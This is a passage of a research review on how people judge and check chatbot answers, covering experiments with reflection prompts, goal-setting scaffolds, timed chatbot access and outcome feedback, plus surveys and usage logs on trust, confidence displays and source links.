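Reflection prompts can also appear while people are looking something up. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) asked 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin to research how AI is affecting education. The students had up to 25 minutes with Perplexity, an AI search tool that cites its sources, and took notes in a window beside it as if preparing to write an essay. For half of them, a researcher watching over Zoom also sent prompts to the note-taking window at suitable moments.

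| Type of cue | When it appeared | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | At the start | "Think about the qualities you want Perplexity's responses to have." |
| Monitoring | After a reply, up to three times | "How closely does the response align with what you expected?" |
| Comprehension | During a pause, up to twice | Is there anything you don't fully understand? If so, explore the sources or ask follow-up questions. |
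| Broadening perspectives | When the student kept to one viewpoint, up to twice | "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" |
| Consolidation | Near the end | "Write a summary of the main points you have learned about this topic." |

The comparison group had the same notepad without cues. This was a fairly demanding comparison because taking notes already encourages people to think about what they read.

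| Average per student | Without cues | With cues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4.25 | 6.20 |
| Topics covered by the queries | 2.60 | 4.90 |
| Queries that sought understanding | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| Queries that challenged a claim or dug deeper | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| Sources opened | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Students who pursued an idea with a follow-up query | 50% | 80% |

Students with cues explored nearly twice as many topics as those without, which is the study's clearest result. They were also more likely to follow up on an idea, but the numbers were small (16 students compared with 10). That difference was just significant (p = .047), and a common correction for small samples would raise the p-value to about .10. The other differences in the table could have been due to chance.

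The cues may have worked partly by discouraging students from stopping early. Six of the 20 students without cues finished within ten minutes, and four of those six had sent only one query, the assigned topic itself. Only one student with cues stopped that soon. But some of the measured increase in follow-up questions may show only that students followed directions, because the comprehension cue included an instruction to ask them.

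Students rated the orienting cue the least helpful, and some didn't see the point of it or didn't know what qualities to ask for. They forgot the comprehension cue more often than any other, perhaps because it arrived when they were pausing to think. Some ignored cues that interrupted their writing. When the consolidation cue prompted a summary, one student had Perplexity write one and then summarised that.

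The monitoring cue has a weakness that better wording wouldn't fix. It has people compare a reply with what they expected, so a wrong reply that fits their expectations still passes. Several students found nothing surprising and moved on. The law student has no idea which Arkansas county to expect, so Polk County wouldn't seem surprising either.

Students rated the cue about missing perspectives the most helpful. One realised that Perplexity had listed only the benefits of AI in education, and then asked about the drawbacks. People can notice that kind of gap without already knowing the missing facts. In the planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues, people who read the AI's list tended to miss the step it left out, and a cue like this might have helped them.

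Singh and colleagues asked students whether the note-taking tool had helped them identify misconceptions, and the average ratings were similar with cues (2.75 out of 5) and without (2.60). The researchers didn't check whether the replies or the students' notes were accurate.

### Setting goals before the chatbot writes

Reflection can also come before the chatbot produces anything. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested an interface that made people think about their goals first. The 297 participants, all in the United States, used GPT-5.3 to write two professional briefs, one for a city on a four-day week for its employees and one for a company on launching hybrid work.

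For the first brief, about half of the participants had a scaffold, meaning temporary support. After they typed a request, a panel prompted them to specify the main message, intended reader, desired effect on the reader, purpose and level of detail. A second panel then offered ways to break the task down, such as different structures for the brief and issues to consider. The AI used their choices when writing the draft. For the second brief, everyone had an ordinary chat window.

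| | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold on the first brief |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 16.4 minutes | 27.8 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.6 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Workload on first brief (1 to 10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Workload on second brief | 3.93 | 4.08 |
| Quality of prompts for second brief (0 to 39) | 11.1 | 14.4 |
| Remembered topic of first brief | 46% | 65% |
| Remembered topic of second brief | 38% | 54% |

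The scaffold improved the briefs, but the size of the improvement depends on who graded them. On a four-point scale, GPT-5.4 rated the first brief 0.09 points higher with the scaffold. The second brief, written after the scaffold was removed, scored 0.07 points higher. Human raters, who graded a sample of 107 briefs, found differences of more than 0.4 points for both the first and second briefs. Unlike GPT-5.4, they saw the visual formatting, and briefs written with the scaffold had more headings, so layout may have swayed them. GPT-5.4 also used a narrower range of scores than people did, which would shrink any difference.

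People who had used the scaffold also wrote clearer, better-organised prompts for the second brief. But 37% of them pasted in much of the task's wording as their prompt, compared with 44% of the other group.

The memory result provides little evidence about whether people understood or had checked what they had written. Three days later, the researchers asked what topic each brief had been about, and counted an answer as correct even if it named the other brief's topic. The test therefore measured whether people remembered the subject at all. Only 159 people returned for it, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

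Participants also answered 13 questionnaire items about how they set goals, planned, divided up tasks and wrote. Only scores on the item about breaking a task into smaller steps rose reliably with the scaffold. People didn't report setting clearer goals, although the goals in their later prompts were clearer.

Participants also rated the AI as less helpful when they had the scaffold, by a third of a point on a five-point scale, and felt less in control. People's ratings of helpfulness also did not reliably match what had helped them in the study of AI plans by Ghosh and colleagues. Kewenig and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate the quality of their briefs or find errors in them, so the better briefs don't show that self-assessment improved.

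### When students get access to a chatbot

Changing when people can use a chatbot might affect their self-assessment even without reflection prompts. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) had 105 students in Barcelona read three short texts about social media and self-image. After each text, students had to answer three multiple-choice questions correctly, one at a time, to move on.

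One group could use a chatbot throughout, a second had no access, and a program controlled when the third could use it. The researchers had trained the program on simulated students, rewarding it for unlocking the chatbot after a student had struggled and penalising it for unlocking the chatbot too early. In the third group, 43% never used the chatbot.

The students played a drawing game to take their minds off the texts, then took a test without AI and judged whether each answer was right. The researchers discarded one faulty question, leaving eight.

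| | Chatbot always available | Timed access | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36 | 37 | 32 |
| Test score (of 8) | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Correct judgements (of 8) | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| Bias | +1.28 | +0.92 | +1.34 |
| Right answers judged right (calculated) | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Wrong answers judged right (calculated) | 52% | 51% | 64% |

Students with timed access to the chatbot scored higher than those who always had it and made more correct judgements about their answers. The timed-access group didn't differ reliably from students without a chatbot on either measure. Rotter and colleagues describe the result as a recalibration of people's self-assessment, but the number of correct judgements also depends on how well students score, since a student who calls every answer right will make more correct judgements by scoring higher.

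The published averages are enough to separate the two. If students get s answers right, judge j answers right and make m correct judgements out of 8, then:

right answers judged right = (m + s + j − 8) ÷ 2

With timed access, participants got an average of 5.11 answers right (s) and judged 5.95 answers accurately (m). Adding the bias to the score gives 6.03 answers that they judged right (j). By the formula, 4.5 of these were right, which means participants judged 89% of their right answers to be right. The other 1.5 were wrong, which is 51% of their 2.89 wrong answers.

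Students with timed access were better than those with constant access at recognising their right answers, but no better at spotting their wrong ones. Both groups thought about half of their wrong answers were right. The timed-access group also scored higher on the test, which alone would have produced just under half of its gain in correct judgements, even if its students had recognised right and wrong answers at the same rates as the constant-access group.

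Constant access to the chatbot didn't increase overestimation either. The bias was +1.28 with constant access and +1.34 without any chatbot. Similarly, ChatGPT users and people working alone overestimated about equally in the second logic study.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of students suggests. The researchers gave everyone in each of the nine sessions the same kind of access, so one unusually able or tired group could have shifted the results, but the statistical tests treated the students as if each had been assigned separately. Some students also noticed that wrong answers could unlock the chatbot, which tempted at least one of them to answer wrongly on purpose.

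The students also rated their metacognitive awareness in a questionnaire before and after the experiment. Changes in those ratings didn't differ between the groups, even though the groups differed in how they judged their answers. Self-reports of good habits can't replace a comparison with actual results, which only two of these four studies made.

| Study | What people received | How the study measured self-assessment | Result |
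|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | Feedback on their use of AI, a reward, or both | Against a true score | No reliable difference in bias or AUC |
| Rotter and colleagues | Constant, timed or no access to a chatbot | Against a true score, and by self-report | More correct judgements with timed than constant access; no difference in self-reports |
| Kewenig and colleagues | Panels for setting goals and dividing up the task | By self-report only | One of 13 items rose |
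| Singh and colleagues | Cues during an AI search | Not measured | – |

### Telling people which answers were right

None of these four studies showed people how their estimates or confidence compared with their results. The closest test of outcome feedback with a chatbot is a series of four experiments by Jones and colleagues. People learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong, but only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation.

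The 123 students in that experiment noticed how reliable their assistant was. When they rated afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often it had been wrong, the average was 3.0 for the assistant that had been right in the first four conversations, 4.6 for the one that had been right in half of them, and 5.6 for the one that had always been wrong. The table shows how often they adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

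| Conversation | Assistant always right in the first four | Right in half | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 77% | 56% |
| Fourth | 95% | 54% | 35% |
| Fifth | 95% | 80% | 61% |

The fifth conversation was about a question the student had felt unsure about. Even after watching the assistant get four questions in a row wrong, students adopted its answer 61% of the time. They knew it was unreliable but had little confidence in their own answer.

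They had learned how often to follow the assistant, but the feedback didn't help them tell its true claims from its false ones in that last conversation. Across all three groups, they accepted its false claims 82% of the time and its true ones 76%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

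A chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of getting four questions in a row right, so most users who asked four questions would see no errors. For a chatbot that is right half the time, the chance is 6%. Users of an accurate chatbot would need feedback on many answers before they saw enough errors to learn from.

A user could learn more from those errors if the errors followed a pattern. Suppose the law student in the earlier example checks all 20 of the chatbot's answers and finds that 8 gave obscure details, such as place names, and that 4 of those 8 were wrong. If the next 20 answers follow the same pattern, distrusting obscure details will work as well as the "low confidence" label did. A student who learned only their total score would have no such rule. The bonus for accurate estimates in the logic studies gave people no information about their errors.

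The experiment by Jones and colleagues can't show how long such learning lasts, because the fifth conversation took place in the same session as the other four. Outside the laboratory, the chatbot may also change. Newer models sometimes guess more than the ones they replace, so someone who learned when to trust the older model might trust the newer one too much.

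## Surveys, interviews and usage logs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose which cue, question or delay people would encounter. Surveys and logs show how people check answers without these additions. Surveys can cover months of ordinary use, but they depend on people noticing and remembering what they do. Logs record behaviour directly but miss anything outside the chat window.

### What people say they check

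In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they checked its answers some of the time, 39 said never, and 14 said always. The "some of the time" group could include people who check one answer in a hundred and people who check nearly all of them.

The most common checks were looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had said about the topic. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. Yet 79% of respondents thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, and 59% thought so for everyday matters such as recipes. People may rarely ask about confidence because they expect the chatbot to say when it is unsure, or because they don't trust what it says about its own confidence,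 but the survey doesn't show which.

About 81% said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past 30 days, though a third of these said it happened rarely. People can only report the errors they notice, so someone who reports none may still have received some. The law student, for example, would have counted the Polk County reply as accurate if they had never looked up the farm's location.

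About 45% of respondents were quite or extremely confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, and only 5% were not at all confident. In a later experiment by the same researchers, participants from the same polling company's panel could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

On a five-point scale, respondents' agreement with "I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false" averaged 3.1, close to neutral. People who check only answers that seem obviously false will miss plausible errors such as the Polk County reply. When asked what motivates them to check, 59% chose wanting accurate information for themselves and 39% chose high stakes.

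### What a confidence figure means to users

Two months before the survey, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI daily or weekly. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects and displaying its confidence in various ways. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what its confidence meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview.

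Suppose a chatbot writes the law student a page about *Loveless v. Diehl* that contains 20 factual claims, and marks the page "85% confident". The student could interpret that label in any of the ways the interviewees did.

| What the student thinks 85% means | What the student would expect |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | The page probably has no errors |
| The share of the answer that is right | Three of the 20 claims are wrong |
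| How closely the answer follows its source | Some of the page departs from the source, which may itself be wrong |
| The chatbot has already checked | Little or nothing is left to check |

An interviewee who took the last view saw no need to verify an answer if the chatbot was very confident: "I wouldn't need to do that". Even a well-calibrated percentage could therefore lead people to check too little if they misread it. Most interviewees still preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, though some said a number means little without knowing how the system calculated it.

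Interviewees treated source links as proof, and one thought that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research. The same person had followed links to websites that were fake or didn't exist. Another said they probably wouldn't check a source if they were in a rush. They preferred designs that showed the relevant passage from the source, because that would save them having to find it. The interviews covered only eight young people, so they can't show how common these interpretations are.

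### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, such as drafting a document or looking up a fact, for a total of 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

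People reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included all the ratings together and accounted for each person contributing several examples. The last column of the table shows the model's results for a person who starts with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking.

| Increase in | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking | New chance, starting from 60% |
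|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the AI, by one point | −50% | 43% |
| Confidence in oneself, by one point | +30% | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluating the output, by one point | +36% | 67% |
| General tendency to reflect on work, by one standard deviation | +68% | 72% |
| General trust in generative AI, by one standard deviation | No detectable change | 60% |

Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself therefore had opposite associations. General trust in AI added nothing to the model once it included people's confidence in the AI for the particular task. Researchers who asked only about general trust could have missed the association.

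The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. The nature of the task could explain both the confidence and the lack of thought. Someone who asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling in an email has good reason to be confident in it and little to think about. The analysis controlled for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but these categories are too broad to capture how hard each task was. Thinking less could also keep people confident, since those who rarely examine the output find fewer mistakes. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish causation.

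The measure of critical thinking is uncertain too. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it, especially when they were happy with the result. The participants also skewed young (72% were under 35) and already used AI regularly.

The survey also didn't measure the quality of the AI's output. People may have scrutinised it less on tasks where it was reliable, which would be well-calibrated trust, or they may have been confident in it for no good reason. Both would produce the same association, so the result alone isn't evidence of overreliance.

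Trust in the AI was the most common reason people gave in writing for not thinking critically, mentioned by 83 of the 319. Another 58 described difficulty inspecting the output, for example because they didn't know the subject, and 44 lacked time. One sales worker had a daily quota to meet and didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". A reflection prompt might help people who hadn't thought of checking, but it doesn't give the others the knowledge or time they need to check.

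### Asking a chatbot about health

Ramesh and colleagues watched 15 people use a chatbot and asked them to think aloud. Each person imagined being in two of six situations, such as having migraines or trouble sleeping, and looked for information about them. The researchers built the chat window to resemble ordinary ones and ran it on GPT-4o. They sorted their observations by stage, and the table shows in brackets how many of the 15 people each one applies to.

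| Stage | What people found hard | What some of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a prompt | Knowing how to begin (9), describing bodily sensations (11) | Typed every symptom into one long prompt (6), or added symptoms over several turns (5) |
| Judging the reply | Getting more than they had asked for (7), working out how to interpret long blocks of text (8) | Read the headings or highlighted phrases (5), skipped to the closing summary (4), or compared the reply with familiar health websites (5) |
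| Asking again | Knowing how to reword the question (7), getting much the same reply each time (5) | Tried other wordings (8), or told the chatbot to ask the questions (6) |
| Deciding how to use the answer | Keeping the conversation on their own question (7) | Treated suggested causes as ideas to investigate (7), or stopped once the chatbot mentioned medicines or tests (4) |

People sometimes used weak tests to decide whether to trust the chatbot. Before sharing personal details, some asked trial questions whose answers they already knew, such as "what are migraines?" A chatbot can define migraine correctly and still be wrong about what is causing a particular person's headaches. Six people checked whether the first lines of the reply restated their question properly, and felt more confident if they did. An accurate restatement shows that the chatbot has picked up the details, but not that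 its advice is right. People in the experiment on clarifying questions may have made a similar mistake when they accepted faulty plans that matched their stated preferences.

Comparing the reply with a trusted health website is a better test because it brings in outside evidence. Three people asked the chatbot for references, which worked less well because some were research papers they couldn't follow.

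Before the session, participants filled in a questionnaire about how well they monitor and steer their own thinking, and scored 16 out of 19 on average. The scores did not reflect the difficulties they then described aloud, so a questionnaire of this kind would be a poor way to find out who needs help.

The study describes strategies but doesn't measure which led people to judge answers more accurately. The situations were also imaginary, and people who are really ill may be more anxious or more careful.

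### Behaviour that goes with accepting errors

If a chatbot could detect from people's behaviour that they were relying on it too much, it could interrupt only those people. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people from two universities. With help from a GPT-4 chatbot, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task.

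The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make plausible errors and defend them. It gave a wrong ranking, altered 11 facts from the article and included 20 false details about Copenhagen, such as incorrect admission prices. For the summary and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of these errors that remained in a person's work. For the ranking, they measured it as how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it.

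A program split the logs into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped those with similar actions. Liu and colleagues kept the groups whose link to overreliance also appeared in data they had set aside, and identified five patterns.

| Behaviour | Task | People who relied too much | People who relied less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted one to three times a minute, and sometimes edited the text |
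| Reading the task | Summary, trip | No pattern found | Read the task closely near the start |
| Going back to the reply | Ranking | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read the reply, then ranked several items on their own |
| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Pausing before a prompt | Ranking | Paused for a long time, then wrote a follow-up question | No pattern found |

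The last pattern, seen in only nine people, is the most surprising because it looks like reflection. These users stopped, doubted the answer and asked the chatbot about it, but tended to accept its reply. One objected that "there is no air on the moon", and one explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". They were checking a possible error with the same chatbot that had made it, and the researchers had instructed that chatbot to defend its answers.

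Liu and colleagues suggest that a system could respond to these behaviours. For example, it could highlight names and numbers for checking when a user pastes frequently, or suggest another source when a user repeats similar prompts. They did not test any of these responses, and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

Another problem is that every participant's chatbot gave wrong information, so quick copying always looked like a mistake, even though it saves time when the answer is right. In the earlier set of 20 legal questions, a student who pasted in every answer would set off a copying trigger 20 times, 14 of them for right answers. Behaviour can show that someone isn't checking, but a useful trigger also needs a sign that the answer may be wrong, such as the "low confidence" label.

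The conditions may also have encouraged copying, because Liu and colleagues set the difficulty so that people would need the chatbot to finish in time. They also gave each person a single overreliance score per task and applied it to every stretch of that person's activity, so the analysis can't show that a particular paste introduced a particular error.

### What deployed chatbots show

Source links are the best-documented cue in the chatbots people actually use. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined nine systems in July 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. All nine placed references within the text of their answers, and seven responded when the user hovered over one, for instance by showing a preview. Claude gave 10 references per answer, while ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek 2.1.

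The study covers only references, not general warnings, study modes or displays of confidence. Companies also change their products often, so the study is at best a rough guide to what users see in late 2026.

The presence of links can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones when almost every answer has them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) told six models to cite any sources they consulted. The share of responses with at least one link ranged from 85% for Gemini 3 Pro to 98% for Gemini 3 Flash, and how often a model cited sources did not predict its accuracy. Users have to read a source to learn whether it supports the answer.

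Written warnings can be inconsistent. Five participants in the health study noticed that the chatbot sometimes added a disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor". Three found the disclaimer helpful. Others were confused because it appeared in one reply and not the next, and wondered whether the chatbot had moved from giving information to giving advice.

Anthropic's *Discernment toolkit* offers prompts that people can give to Claude. With one of them, Claude asks what a piece of work is for and how such work usually goes wrong, then turns the answers into a checklist for future drafts. This resembles the reflection prompts in the previous section, except that the user has to ask for it, so only people who already want to check their work are likely to use it.

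Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* compares conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document or a piece of code, with those in which it didn't. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index*, the analysis covered nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, 12.3% of which contained artifacts.

| What users did | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
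|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

People gave more instructions when they wanted a finished product but questioned the result slightly less. The Decoder concludes that users check output less the more polished it looks. But the figures only compare conversations with and without artifacts, and don't measure how polished the output was. Users may also test code by running it, which a conversation log wouldn't show.

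The same data are relevant to requiring more than one prompt. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that when people refined their requests over several turns, they were 17.1 points more likely to point out missing context and 14.7 points more likely to question the reasoning. Longer conversations give people more chances to do both, and careful people may write more prompts. Anthropic notes that the data can't yet prove causation.

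To show that a feature improves judgement, a company would have to compare the decisions of users with and without it, scoring them against correct answers. These logs don't include such a comparison. Company researchers have contributed to experiments of this general kind. For example, four of the six researchers on the experiment with confidence labels and source icons worked at Meta. But that experiment used screenshots of an invented chatbot, so it doesn't show how any company's own product affects its users.

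### Reported and observed checking

Researchers have recorded how people check answers on screen, and these records can be compared with what people say they do. Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six factual questions with a chatbot that was right half the time, while a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Ouyang and Narechania logged how 12 students used references when asked to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots.

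| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Survey answers | 95% check some of the time; reviewing the chatbot's sources is among the most common checks |
| Lee and colleagues | Written accounts of work tasks | 36% described checking against outside sources, and 7% described checking the sources the AI cited |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Mouse activity | Rates of hovering over and clicking on references stayed below 25% for every chatbot |
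| Yazan and colleagues | Pages visited | The chatbot's own links made up 1% of visits to pages other than AI tools |

The low rates don't contradict the 95%, because someone who opens one link a month does check some of the time. The bigger discrepancy is that people say they often review the chatbot's own sources, but in the logs they seldom opened them. Survey respondents may count glancing at a website's name as reviewing a source. They may also tick a sensible habit when they see it on a list, which would explain why so few of the workers in the survey by Lee and colleagues mentioned it unprompted.

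The logs also have limits. Yazan and colleagues put a "Web Search" button that opened Google results for the question next to the chatbot, so searching was at least as easy as following a link. The students in the study by Ouyang and Narechania had no personal stake in the answers. They used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Their satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references.

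In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted other AI tools tended to be more accurate, but people who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages did not. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results, so a quick search could lead people back to the same mistake. Comparing chatbots is among the checks that survey respondents reported least.

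Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Checking out of habit will catch some errors but takes just as much effort when the answer is right. People who trust chatbots out of habit will miss errors they could have caught with a quick look at a good source.
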